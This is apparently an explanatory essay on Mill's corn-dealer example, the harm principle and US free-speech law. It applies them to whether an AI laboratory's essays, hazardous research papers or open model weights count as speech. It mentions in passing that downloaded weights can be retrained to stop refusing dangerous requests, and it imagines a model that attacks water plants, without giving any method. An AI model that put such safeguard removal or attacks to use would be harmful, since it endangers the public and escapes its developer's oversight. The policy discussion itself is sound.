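# Mill's corn-dealer example and whether releasing AI research or model weights is speech or action

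## Mill's corn-dealer example and the question it raises about AI releases

The corn-dealer example is a short passage near the start of the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's defence of individual freedom against both the state and public opinion. Mill has just argued that people should be free to hold and publish any opinion, and he is turning to actions, which he says nobody thinks should be equally free. He concedes that even opinions "lose their immunity" when the circumstances make voicing them "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". His example is the opinion "that corn-dealers are starvers of the poor". Mill thinks people should be left in peace if they merely circulate this opinion through the press, but may justly be punished if they deliver it "to an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer" or pass it round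 the same mob on a placard.

AI developers publish research papers, and some also publish their models. A stranger may use either to do harm. People who defend such releases often call them speech, while people who want to restrict them tend to compare them to handing out a dangerous tool. Mill's example is useful for testing both descriptions because it keeps the words fixed and varies the circumstances. Separately, American courts have argued since the 1990s over whether computer code counts as speech under the US Constitution.

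### Corn dealers and the crowds at their doors

In British usage "corn" meant grain, especially wheat for bread. A corn dealer bought it when it was cheap, stored it, and sold it later in the year or in another town. This looked terrible in a bad year, when the dealer had often contracted with farmers at an ordinary price and now sold at a famine price to people who could barely afford a loaf. Adam Smith, in the part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) headed *Of Systems of Political Economy*, observed that in years of scarcity the poor "impute their distress to the avarice of the corn merchant", whose stores they might plunder and destroy. Smith also cites a statute of Edward VI under which anyone who bought grain to resell it faced two months in prison for a first offence and, for a third, the pillory and the loss of all his goods.

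Food riots made up two out of every three crowd actions in eighteenth-century England, according to a count reported in Griffin's *Rural Workers and the Role of the Rural*. One episode from London closely resembles Mill's scene. In July 1800 a jury convicted a grain dealer named Rusby of buying ninety quarters of oats at 41 shillings a quarter and selling thirty of them the same day, in the same market, at 44. The judge, Lord Kenyon, congratulated the jurors on doing their country a great service. That September someone pasted placards on the Monument, promising cheap bread if people assembled at the Corn Market on Monday. More than a thousand came, and after dark some of the rioters broke into Rusby's house and searched it from top to bottom, meaning to hang him, but he had escaped through the back.

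Mill names no real incident, and riots of this kind had mostly ended by 1859. *Food Riots in England, 1792–1818* dates their decline to the first decades of the century. *London, Volume 3*, a nineteenth-century account of the city, says that few people would still applaud Kenyon's denunciations of corn dealers.

Mill himself thought the opinion was false. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he argued that a dealer who foresees a shortage buys early, which raises the price early. People then eat less bread sooner, leaving more grain for the worst months. He also argued that dealers as a group cannot profit from a scarcity they create. If withholding a million quarters of grain raises the price by ten shillings, bringing them back to market will lower it by as much. Mill allowed for exceptions, such as when dealers who collect grain from villages to supply towns spread a shortage to places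 that would have escaped it. But he concluded that nobody gained more from the trade than the poor did.

The first half of the example, called the press case here, therefore covers an opinion that Mill considered wrong and unfair to a useful class of people, and that could do them considerable harm if enough readers believed it. He would protect it anyway. Mill had cared about press freedom and the grain trade since his youth. *Mill on Politics & Society* (Brady, 1977) describes him in the 1820s campaigning for a free press and attacking the great landowners' interest in the corn laws, the duties that kept foreign grain out.

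### What changes between the press and the mob

In the second half of the example, Mill keeps the opinion the same but changes the audience and its situation. The difference isn't between print and speech, because the mob case includes a placard, which is also written. Newspaper readers are scattered, read at different times, and can look up what the corn dealer's friends have to say. The mob is already angry and standing at a particular corn dealer's door. Expressing the opinion to the mob there urges it to commit a particular harmful act, and this report uses "positive instigation" in that sense from here on.

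In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Jeffrey Howard treats time as the decisive feature of Mill's example. On his reading, the state may restrict speech when harm would follow before anyone could reply, and must allow it when there is time for discussion. This is one of several readings, and Mill's phrase needs closer analysis to establish how many separate conditions it contains.

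The example relies on the rule that readers now call the harm principle. Mill writes in his first chapter that society may use power over one of its members against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Mill applies the rule to both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion".

Harm to others is therefore necessary to justify coercion, but not always sufficient. Mill protects a hostile article in the press, for example, even though it can hurt a corn dealer's business. Howard's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats Mill's defence of free discussion as a partial exception to the harm principle, one that permits much harmful speech for the sake of what public argument achieves. But Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, points out that the liberty Mill called absolute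 covers only thought and discussion, not all communication. Anyone who wants to use Mill's strongest language to defend an AI release must first show that the release is discussion.

### Three releases by one laboratory

Suppose that one AI laboratory puts three things on its website in the same week.

- **Release A** is an essay arguing that legal limits on AI are a form of tyranny.
- **Release B** is a research paper describing a hazardous method, say an automated way of breaking into the computers that run water plants.
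- **Release C** is the downloadable weights of a model that can carry the method out. A user names a target and the model does the work.

Which of these resembles the printed opinion, and which the placard?

Release A seems to be an easy case. It is a general political opinion that anybody may answer in print, much like "private property is robbery", which Mill also mentions in the passage. But A would lose its immunity if the laboratory's director read the essay aloud to a furious crowd outside the home of the official who enforces the limits, because that would be the same as Mill's mob case.

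The other two releases, B and C, both look like the press case on the features that Mill varied. The laboratory sends them out exactly as a newspaper sends out an article, to scattered strangers, with no crowd and no house in view. A natural first guess, that C is the placard and B falls somewhere in between, instead ranks the releases by how close each comes to the damage.

B and C also differ from Mill's example in what they add. The men outside the corn dealer's house already have fists and stones, and the speaker adds the resolve to use them. B and C add no resolve, but a reader of B who already wants to attack a water plant learns how to do it, and a user of C does not even need to learn. Neither half of Mill's example includes anything quite like this, so an argument that applies it to B or C has to explain which features of the example matter and why.

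### Source code, object code and weights

Much of the legal argument depends on what kind of thing a laboratory publishes. Programmers write source code in languages that other people can read, such as Python or JavaScript. A computer cannot use it until another program has translated it into object code, which is in machine language and meant for machines. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New Jersey, relied on this distinction in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, its February 2026 ruling on computer files for 3D-printed guns.

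Model weights fit neither description well. A modern language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights, often many billions. The program fixes the order in which the computer multiplies and adds, and the weights determine the output. Training produces the weights automatically, starting from more or less random values. The computer predicts the next word in a stretch of text, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to make the right word more probable, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The finished file contains only decimals, and although specialists can work out parts of what the weights do, they cannot read the file as they would read a program.

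A developer can make a model available while keeping the weights on its own servers, with customers sending requests and getting answers over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account, or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines where the developer can't see how it is used, and train it further, including in ways that stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can later delete the weights from its website but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

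This matters for release C because the laboratory cannot step in once the weights are out. If it sold access to the same model instead, it might notice a user attacking a water plant and cut them off halfway through.

### The legal vocabulary

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech, or of the press", and the courts hold state governments to the same rule. Judges distinguish coverage, which is whether the Amendment applies to an act at all, from protection, which is whether the Amendment defeats the regulation in question. A court can therefore uphold a regulation even when the act it restricts is covered.

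The case about gun files shows the difference between coverage and protection. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey made it a crime to distribute code for 3D-printing a firearm to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. A court first decides whether giving someone such a file counts as speech, which is a question of coverage. Only if it does will the court decide whether the state's reasons are good enough to justify the law anyway, which is a question of protection.

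If a law burdens covered speech, the court applies one of two main levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny usually applies to laws that single out speech for what it communicates. The government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is more lenient and usually applies when the government is aiming at something other than the message. The law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than that interest requires.

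A prior restraint is an official ban or licence requirement that blocks publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts are particularly suspicious of such restraints. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* raised this problem for software, because a professor needed an export licence before he could publish his encryption code.

These terms do not require a judge to classify every act as either speech or action, and many acts are both. Howard's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who described protesters' burning of their draft cards during the Vietnam War as "100% action and 100% expression". On Howard's account, the better question is why the state wants to stop the burning. A ban meant to keep citizens from encountering the protesters' view attacks free speech, but a general ban on lighting fires in public probably does not,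 even though it also applies to the protesters.

### A moral test and a legal limit

Mill wrote for a country whose Parliament could pass almost any law. He was telling legislators and the public what they ought to leave alone. The First Amendment is a legal limit that judges enforce against American legislators, whether or not those legislators agree with Mill. Howard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the morality of free speech from the law because a country's law may protect more or less speech than morality requires.

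First Amendment law and Mill's principle can lead to different conclusions about the laboratory's releases. If a court decided that the First Amendment does not cover the weights in release C, Congress could restrict open-weight releases, even of models that endanger nobody, without facing a free-speech objection in court. A follower of Mill would still object to restricting the harmless models, because the restriction prevents no harm to others. Conversely, a legislator might be convinced on Mill's grounds that publishing the paper in release B deserves punishment, but a court could still strike down a law that punished it.

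The First Amendment and the harm principle also differ in whom they restrain. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a journal that rejects the paper in release B violates nobody's constitutional rights, and neither do researchers who agree among themselves to shun the laboratory that wrote it. The journal's decision may well be permissible under the harm principle too, since declining to print something is hardly coercion. The organised shunning is harder to justify, because Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as a form of power and would ask what harm to others the shunning was meant to prevent.

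## What has to be true before Mill would punish an utterance

*On Liberty* is a long defence of free expression with very little about its limits. Cohen-Almagor (2017), in *JS Mill's Boundaries of Freedom of Expression*, counts one paragraph and one footnote on the subject. The paragraph is about corn dealers, and the footnote, near the start of Mill's second chapter, is about tyrannicide, the killing of a tyrant by a private citizen. The paragraph yields four conditions and the footnote two, and Mill's readers disagree about whether all six apply everywhere.

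### The conditions in the corn-dealer passage

The rule that Mill attaches to his example breaks into four parts:

- Someone expresses an opinion.
- The circumstances change what expressing it does.
- In those circumstances, expressing it amounts to positive instigation.
- The thing instigated is a mischievous act.

An opinion here is something one person can believe and another can deny. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, sorts opinions by their content. A newspaper reader and a rioter hold the same opinion if both believe that corn dealers starve the poor, although printing that opinion and shouting it are different acts. Some utterances, such as a password or an order to a subordinate, express no opinion, so they don't have the immunity Mill gives to opinions. It isn't obvious whether a set of instructions expresses an opinion.

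The grammatical form of an utterance is a poor guide to whether Mill would punish it. Jacobson (2021), in *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties of Conscience*, points out that "Workers of the World, Unite!" is phrased as a command but expresses a political opinion when it appears in a manifesto. Conversely, the statement about corn dealers works as a command when made outside the dealer's house.

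To show that circumstances matter, Cohen-Almagor imagines someone uttering the same sentence 400 miles from the corn dealer's house, or to ladies in a Windsor tea-room, and in neither case does anyone riot. Mill's test depends on the hearers' mood, their distance from the target and the time they have to think, but not on whether the opinion is true or what damage it could do by persuading people. In his second chapter, Mill calls it wrong to suppress an opinion however sure one is of its "pernicious consequences".

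Mill doesn't define "positive instigation", but his earlier writing suggests what he meant. *Introduction: Updating Mill on Free Speech* (Turner 2021) quotes an 1834 article in which Mill would let people attack any law or institution, in any terms, short of "direct instigation" to treason or some other specific crime. "Positive" probably means the same as "direct" here. In 1825 Mill had also endorsed Montesquieu's view that words become punishable when they join an act and take on its nature. Montesquieu's example was a man who goes into the public square to urge the king's subjects to revolt. Cohen-Almagor makes a similar distinction between urging people to do something now or very soon and urging them to believe something.

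The speaker outside the corn dealer's house doesn't tell anybody to do anything. Glyn Morgan, whose reading Cohen-Almagor discusses, argues that the example therefore falls short of direct incitement. Jacobson thinks Mill deliberately chose a disguised case. That seems right, because Mill wanted to show an opinion losing its immunity, and "Kill the corn dealer!" isn't an opinion.

"Mischievous" meant harmful in 1859, a stronger sense than it has now. The harm has to come through something the hearers do, so their thinking worse of corn dealers isn't enough. Cohen-Almagor prefers to limit the harmful acts to violence, though he notes the philosopher Herbert Morris's suggestion that Mill would have included incitement to fraud. Turner thinks Mill's wording covers more than violence, and the 1834 article supports him, since Mill referred there to any specific act that the law penalises.

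When all four conditions hold, Mill says the speaker "may justly incur punishment". Because this only permits punishment, a legislature could still decide that prosecuting such people does more harm than good.

### The footnote on killing tyrants

In January 1858 the Italian exile Felice Orsini tried to kill the French emperor, Napoleon III, with bombs outside the Paris opera. Orsini had spent time in England, and the British government prosecuted London publishers over pamphlets defending tyrannicide, but soon dropped the cases. Mill had already written his chapter on free discussion, and he added a footnote objecting to the prosecutions. He wrote that there ought to be "the fullest liberty of professing and discussing" any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, however immoral others consider it.

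Mill would allow punishment for instigating the killing of a particular tyrant, but he sets two conditions. An "overt act" must come after the instigation, and the prosecution must show a "probable connection" between the two. Even then, only the government under attack may punish it. By that rule, Britain could not legitimately punish an instigation aimed at the emperor of France.

Cohen-Almagor fairly complains that "overt act" is unclear. Suppose a politician calls for a tyrant's death, and conspirators plan to kill him but give up because he has too many guards. Or suppose they try, and the guards stop them. The tyrant survives both times, so has an overt act followed in either case? English treason lawyers used the term for any outward step that advanced a plot, such as buying weapons. If Mill borrowed it from them, the foiled attempt counts as an overt act, and the abandoned plan might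 too.

Mill's "probable connection" between speech and act is less than proof that the speech caused the act, but he doesn't say how probable it has to be. The connection is harder to establish when a publisher, such as an AI laboratory, has thousands of readers it can't identify.

Mill mentions no attack on the corn dealer's house, so it is unclear whether the footnote's conditions apply to that case too. According to Cohen-Almagor, K. C. O'Rourke holds that Mill's view rules out punishing even incitement unless violence occurs. Cohen-Almagor himself thinks Mill would punish the speaker whether or not the mob acted.

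O'Rourke has some support in the text. Mill uses the word "instigation" in both the footnote and the corn-dealer passage, and the footnote comes first, so a reader who reaches the corn dealers has already seen the conditions under which Mill would punish instigation.

But features of the tyrant's case explain the extra conditions. A government that punishes instigation against itself is punishing its own critics, and it could easily describe any hostile article as instigation. Making it wait for an overt act limits that abuse. Mill also treats the morality of killing a tyrant as an open question and rests the government's right to punish on self-defence. None of this applies to a corn dealer, a private person whose house nobody has any right to burn. The overt act is also partly evidence that the speech was dangerous, and an angry crowd at the dealer's door already provides much of that evidence.

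Cohen-Almagor's reading is therefore probably the better one, though Mill never settles the matter. Cohen-Almagor also objects on practical grounds that if punishment requires an overt act, it comes only after somebody has been harmed. Mill did accept that governments may take precautions against crimes before anyone commits them, but that is a different power from punishing a speaker.

### Publishing as conduct that concerns other people

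Mill counts publishing an opinion as conduct that affects others. In his first chapter he places it in "that part of the conduct of an individual which concerns other people", but he protects it because, he says, it matters almost as much as freedom of thought, rests largely on the same grounds, and is "practically inseparable" from it. These conditions therefore don't sort speech from action, although Mill encourages that reading when he introduces the corn dealers by contrasting opinions with actions.

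Jacobson disputes how much Mill concedes here. Mill writes that publishing "may seem to fall under a different principle" because it concerns others, and he might mean that it only seems to. Jacobson thinks the immunity survives on either reading. He puts more weight on Mill's claim that the liberty to publish is "practically inseparable" from the liberty of thought, where he takes "practically" to mean "in practice" rather than "almost". People find out whether their beliefs are justified by arguing with others, so someone who may not speak cannot think properly either.

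The philosopher David Lewis was unconvinced by this passage. He argued that conduct affecting others isn't protected just because it is linked to private thought, and gave the example of a religion that demands human sacrifice. Jacobson replies that a believer who sacrifices someone is carrying out the belief, whereas one who argues for sacrifice is only stating it.

On either reading of the sentence, "speech or action?" is a misleading question to put to Mill, because a newspaper article is both. It is more useful to ask whether an utterance has immunity to begin with, and whether the circumstances have taken it away. Mill granted that publishing a newspaper article is an act with consequences for strangers, so the objection that releasing weights is such an act does not distinguish it from publishing an article.

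### Why Mill grants the immunity

In *Mill's Liberal Principles and Freedom of Expression*, Brink (2009) lists Mill's four reasons for not suppressing opinions. A suppressed opinion may be true. It may be false but contain part of the truth. Even a wholly false opinion keeps people from holding the true one as mere dogma. A truth that nobody challenges gradually loses its meaning for the people who repeat it.

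The corn dealers illustrate the last two reasons well, since Mill thought the accusation against them was false. Someone who has only heard that corn dealers are respectable does not understand the trade, but would come to understand it if they read the accusation in a newspaper and had to work out why storing grain in autumn helps the poor in spring.

Mill also accuses censors of assuming their own infallibility. Turner takes this to mean that they claim to know better than everyone who will consider the question after them. Brink objects that a censor can admit to being fallible and still act on the best available evidence. He thinks Mill's better reply is that people who know they make mistakes should generally keep the discussion open.

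Brink finds the appeal to truth weak on its own, because if censors suppressed only false beliefs, Mill's first two reasons would give nobody a ground for complaint. The stronger argument is about deliberation. People need to hear rival views to compare alternatives and justify their beliefs, and censors prevent this even when they suppress only errors. Brink cautions that more options don't always improve people's thinking, because people with limited time can't consider them all. Turner also finds a political reason in Mill, which is that public discussion lets citizens hold their rulers to account.

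All of these benefits come from somebody hearing an opinion and thinking about it. This clearly applies to an essay on AI policy, less clearly to a technical method, and less clearly still to a file of numerical weights.

### Whether the speaker has to intend the harm

Cohen-Almagor defines instigation as speech that the speaker intends to lead to a harmful act, or at least utters recklessly, in circumstances that favour the act. Jacobson denies that an intention to harm corn dealers is what makes speech lose its immunity. These views don't quite conflict. Jacobson points out that Mill would leave alone a writer who hopes to bring about political change disastrous for the dealers. This shows that a wish to harm isn't enough to justify punishment, but not that Mill would punish people who had no such wish and no idea of the danger.

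Suppose a newsboy shouting the day's headline about corn dealers walks round a corner and finds himself in front of the mob. The words and the crowd are exactly those in Mill's example, but punishing him would be strange. It would be much less strange if he saw the mob's torches and kept shouting. Recklessness looks like a sensible minimum for punishment, although Mill says nothing in the passage about the speaker's state of mind.

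Cohen-Almagor later demotes intention to a secondary factor, along with manner of delivery, because astute politicians hide their aims. He treats the content and circumstances of the speech as essential. Whether recklessness is enough to justify punishment matters a lot for AI developers, because they rarely want anyone to misuse what they publish but often know that somebody might.

### Whether the mob case applies the harm principle

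Brink treats the mob case as an application of the harm principle. On his reading, society may restrict speech on the same terms as other conduct because speech can cause harm. Mill supports this reading in the sentence after the corn-dealer example, where he writes that society may control "acts of whatever kind" that harm others without justifiable cause.

Jacobson argues that harm can't explain why Mill treats the two cases differently. A successful press campaign could cost the dealers far more than a few broken windows, yet Mill protects the campaign and would punish the man with the placard outside the house. Jacobson concludes that the freedom Mill defends never included incitement, just as it doesn't include fraud, so punishing the man makes no exception to it.

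Brink can answer this with his definition of harm. He counts an action as harmful, in Mill's sense, only if it violates or imminently threatens an important interest in which somebody has a right. The dealer has a right not to have his house burned down, but no right to the public's good opinion or to laws that keep him in business. So the mob threatens a harm and the campaign doesn't, even if the campaign loses him more money.

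Brink and Jacobson therefore reach the same verdict on the corn dealers. They disagree about a printed opinion that does endanger someone's rights. On Brink's reading, Mill would have a reason to restrict it, which he would weigh against the opinion's value, while on Jacobson's he would have none.

Other readers doubt that Mill's second chapter depends on the harm principle. Schauer, in *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two of John Stuart Mill's On Liberty*, asks whether Mill protects discussion because it is harmless or despite the harm it can cause. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, takes Mill to hold that expression can harm others and that society could legitimately control it, but should almost never do so. Turner also thinks Mill defends discussion on the ground that its benefits always outweigh its harms.

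Dale Miller, whose article Turner introduces, replies that Mill thinks nearly all discussion poses no risk of harming others without their consent. Mill's remark about "pernicious consequences" makes this reading hard to accept, because he expected some opinions to do damage and defended their expression anyway.

### How far the immunity extends

Jacobson defends the widest version of Mill's immunity for opinions, on which no government may ban an opinion for being false, immoral or harmful. Turner thinks the immunity is narrower and cites Mill's less famous writings. In 1834 Mill wanted the law to restrict publications about a person's private conduct, even true ones. In an 1869 essay on trade unions, he accepted that the police might restrain pickets' offensive language to protect public decency or the public peace.

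Turner also seems to misread Mill's phrase "moments of panic" as an admission that governments may restrict discussion at such times. In the tyrannicide footnote, Mill says that the age of penalties for political discussion has passed in Britain, except in moments of panic. He is observing that frightened governments still impose such penalties, and he calls the prosecutions of 1858 ill-judged.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as discussion. Christopher Macleod, in Turner's summary, defines it as stating and considering claims that can be true or false. Melina Constantine Bell, in the same collection, argues that bigoted insults injure people directly and teach nobody anything, so Mill should be willing to restrict them.

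Cohen-Almagor wants democracies to protect themselves against speech that facilitates harm, and faults Mill for neglecting the harm such speech does in the present. His main example is the campaign against Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, whom opponents of the Oslo peace accords depicted in an SS uniform. Cohen-Almagor believes that Mill would not have tolerated the campaign. An overt act did follow, when an assassin killed Rabin in November 1995. But much of the campaign reached the general public, and others had time to answer it, as with the opinions about corn-dealers that Mill would let circulate through the press.

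*Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* draws the opposite lesson from Mill. It recovers his pessimism about human nature and uses it to defend a legal system that tolerates much false, demeaning and even hateful speech. This is a serious problem for the narrower readings, because if the immunity covers only genuine discussion, some official has to decide what is genuine, and Mill distrusted officials with that power.

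### Brandenburg v. Ohio

The closest test to Mill's in American constitutional law comes from the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed hooded men, some with guns, around a burning cross. Brandenburg told them that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform.

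The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

The resemblance to Mill may reflect his influence. *Understanding Free Speech Values at the Supreme Court* (Chauvin, 2025) reviews a book in which Eric Kasper and Troy Kozma argue that Mill shaped the Court's free-speech decisions and that precedent then preserved his influence.

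Brink compares Mill's view with the "clear and present danger" test from *Schenck v. United States* (1919), in which the Court upheld convictions for distributing leaflets against the military draft. A follower of Mill could accept the test and still object to the result, since leaflets sent to scattered readers look much more like the press case.

*Schenck* is also where Justice Holmes wrote of a man falsely shouting fire in a theatre. *Shouting 'Fire!' in a Theater and Vilifying Corn Dealers* describes this case and Mill's mob as probably the two most famous hypotheticals about free speech. Unlike the speaker before Mill's mob, the man in the theatre frightens people into a stampede without urging them to do anything wrong, so his shout isn't positive instigation. Anyone who wants to punish him on Mill's principles has to appeal to harm directly, or argue that a false alarm isn't the expression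 of an opinion in Mill's sense.

Each element of the *Brandenburg* rule has a rough counterpart in Mill:

- **Directed to.** Prosecutors must prove intent. The Court confirmed in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that speech merely likely to cause disorder isn't punishable as incitement. This is stricter than Mill's test if recklessness is enough for Mill.
- **Imminent.** Mill doesn't use the word, but a mob at the door satisfies it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Court protected an anti-war protester who had shouted about taking the street "later", because he was at most urging lawbreaking at some indefinite time. Mill's footnote is looser. Someone who instigates an assassination could face punishment for it months afterwards.
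- **Lawless action.** The act must break the law, whereas Mill's must do harm. Urging a crowd to hold a peaceful sit-in at a segregated lunch counter could be urging trespass, but Mill would hardly have called the sit-in mischievous.
- **Likely.** A court asks how probable the lawless action was when the speaker spoke, and the action need never happen. This matches Cohen-Almagor's view of the corn dealer. Mill's footnote is stricter, because an overt act must actually follow.

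The *Brandenburg* rule, like Mill's passage, deals with people who urge others to act. Explaining how to commit a crime without urging anyone to do it presents a different problem.

### Release A, condition by condition

Release A is the laboratory's essay calling legal limits on AI a form of tyranny. The table compares posting the essay on the website with the director reading it to the crowd outside the home of the official who enforces those limits.

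| Condition | On the website | Outside the official's home |
|---|---|---|
| An expressed opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Circumstances that change what expressing it does | No: scattered readers with time to reply | Yes: an angry crowd within reach of its target |
| Positive instigation | No | Yes, even if the essay never mentions violence |
| A mischievous act as its object | No | Yes: an attack on the official or the house |
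| An overt act has followed (footnote) | No | Only if the crowd attacks, or perhaps begins to |
| A probable connection (footnote) | No | Easy to establish if an attack follows at once |
| *Brandenburg* | The First Amendment protects it | Punishable only if the director intends an imminent attack and one is likely |

Suppose the laboratory adds a paragraph to its website arguing that citizens may kill tyrants. Under Mill's footnote, anyone may still profess and discuss that doctrine. If the paragraph also names the official and urges readers to kill him, it becomes instigation in a specific case. Mill would then allow punishment if a reader acted on it, even months later, and there was a probable connection between the paragraph and the act. Mill is harsher here than American law. An American prosecutor would struggle to prove incitement, because people read a web page at different times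 and few of them would be about to act. The prosecutor might have to look for another charge, such as making threats.

Outside the official's home, the outcome depends on which reading of Mill one accepts. If the crowd listens to the essay and then goes home, Mill could still punish the director on Cohen-Almagor's reading but not on O'Rourke's. The American prosecutor would have to prove that an attack was likely and that the director wanted one.

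## Persuading people, instructing them and handing them a tool

A publication can contribute to somebody else's crime in three main ways. It can persuade readers that the crime is worth committing, as a pamphlet calling the corn dealer a murderer might. It can instruct readers who want to commit the crime but don't know how, as a pamphlet on making firebombs does. Or it can equip them with something that does part of the work, as handing them a crate of firebombs would. For most of history a publication could hardly equip anyone, because printed text can't carry out a task, but software can.

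Mill's example is only about persuasion, because the speaker gives his listeners nothing but the resolve to act. It is therefore doubtful whether a test based on instigation can apply to someone who doesn't urge anyone to act.

Suppose a locksmith in 1859 prints a guide to opening granary locks. He has no view on corn dealers and doesn't care who buys the guide. If he handed it to the mob at the dealer's door, Mill might well call that instigation, but only because of the mob. Selling it in a bookshop wouldn't be instigation, even if burglars used it to rob many granaries. So the guide keeps its immunity if it is an opinion and never had any if it isn't, and the corn-dealer passage doesn't settle whether it is one.

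### Scanlon's Millian principle

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why persuasion deserves special protection. He defined expression as any act meant to communicate a proposition or an attitude. That includes some bombings, so freedom of expression can't mean that every such act is protected. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scanlon asked which justifications for restricting expression are legitimate.

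His answer, which he called the Millian principle, is that two kinds of harm can't help to justify a legal restriction, even if they would not have happened without the expression:

- harm to people that consists in their coming to hold false beliefs because of it;
- harm from what people then do, if the expression contributed merely by leading them to think the act worth performing.

Scanlon derived this from the view that citizens should be able to accept a legitimate government's authority while still regarding themselves as autonomous. An autonomous person, for Scanlon, is "sovereign in deciding what to believe" and in weighing reasons for action. She can accept that the state may punish her for breaking the law, but she would give up her own judgement about whether to obey if she also let the state keep her from hearing arguments for breaking it.

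Scanlon also argued that if one adult tells another he ought to rob a bank, and the second adult does so, the law should not hold the adviser responsible, because the adviser's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment". Someone who supplies the combination of the safe has also only spoken, but his position is different because the robber can use the combination whatever he thinks about the ethics of robbing banks.

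The MIT notes ask whether the adviser bears less responsibility than the driver of the getaway car. An adviser who talks a hesitant friend into the robbery may have mattered more than a driver whom the friend could easily have replaced. But the argument from autonomy still applies even if the adviser is just as much to blame, because a state that punishes him for being persuasive is deciding which arguments citizens may hear.

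Scanlon then imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen from household materials. Scanlon thought the law could stop him from printing the recipe on handbills or broadcasting it on television, just as it could stop him from giving away the gas in aerosol cans. Either way, the inventor makes everyone less safe by greatly increasing most people's capacity to hurt each other. The principle does not protect him, because the recipe supplies the means for a poisoning and doesn't merely make poisoning seem worthwhile. The argument applies equally to an inventor who means no harm.

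Because the recipe falls outside the principle, the state may count the likely poisonings as a reason to ban it. But the state must weigh them against whatever value the expression has, so a ban isn't automatically justified.

The principle fits Mill's mob example less well. Taken literally, it protects the man with the placard, because he only leads the crowd to think an attack is worth making. Scanlon allowed exceptions where circumstances badly impair people's ability to deliberate, and the crowd's rage could be such a circumstance. Mill's verdict would then depend on how well the crowd can reason. That fits his emphasis on circumstances, but he doesn't say it.

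In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), Scanlon no longer accepted the principle as it stood, because he thought it protected too much. The United States had banned cigarette advertisements from television partly because they made smoking seem worthwhile, a reason the principle rules out. The principle also makes it hard to justify laws against deceptive advertising, which are meant to keep people from forming false beliefs. Scanlon came to treat autonomy as one important interest to weigh against other interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders.

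These doubts weaken the protection for persuasion, including release A (the essay against legal limits on AI), although political argument would still carry great weight under Scanlon's later view. The inventor's case is unchanged, because even the stronger principle didn't protect him.

### Orders, facts and material with two uses

In *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language* (1989), the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt instead separated assertions of fact and value from what he called situation-altering utterances, such as orders, offers, agreements and some threats. The offer "I'll pay you £500 to burn the granary" gives the hearer a new incentive, not information about granaries. Greenawalt thought the usual reasons for protecting speech hardly apply to utterances like this.

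A recipe doesn't fit this category, because it is an assertion of fact that was just as true before anyone wrote it down. Greenawalt therefore needed another reason to let the law punish people who supply facts to criminals. He argues that such statements add little to listeners' general understanding when they are simply a means of getting a crime committed. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted this argument in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), its ruling on a murder manual. The argument is convincing for a whispered safe combination but much less so for a research paper, which people publish to add to general understanding.

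Papers like that are the main difficulty for the American law professor Eugene Volokh in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). The version of his definition in a talk announcement from Stanford CIS (2004), an internet-law centre, covers any communication that "intentionally or not" conveys information making it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes or get away with them. Chemistry textbooks, crime novels and newspaper reports that name a witness can all qualify.

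Most of this material also has lawful uses, and Volokh argues that the dangerous details are often what make it valuable. People who showed that a ballpoint pen could open Kryptonite bicycle locks helped thieves, but they also pushed the manufacturer, which had first issued a bland statement about deterring theft, to offer free replacements. If a researcher announces a serious flaw but isn't allowed to describe it, outsiders can't check the claim and the manufacturer can easily deny it.

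Volokh also explains why an imminence requirement, such as the one in *Brandenburg*, suits incitement but not instruction. A crowd might cool down or hear a counterargument if it had more time. Someone planning a bombing isn't acting on impulse, and instructions are at least as useful to him months beforehand as they are just before the attack. This also counts against applying Howard's reading of Mill to instructions, because the delay that gives critics time to answer an opinion would also give a bomber time to practise.

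In the end Volokh would let American law restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in only three situations:

- The speaker gives it to a few people whom he knows to be likely to use it for a crime.
- It has almost no lawful use, like a published list of other people's passwords.
- It could contribute to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people at once.

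He is confident about the first exception and tentative about the other two. He doubts that the author's intention is a good test for published material, partly because judges and juries would often have to guess at it. He also warns courts not to relabel dangerous speech as conduct, because the label would fit much milder speech just as well. A court that restricts a smallpox recipe should say openly that it does so because of the scale of the harm.

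### How American courts have treated instructions

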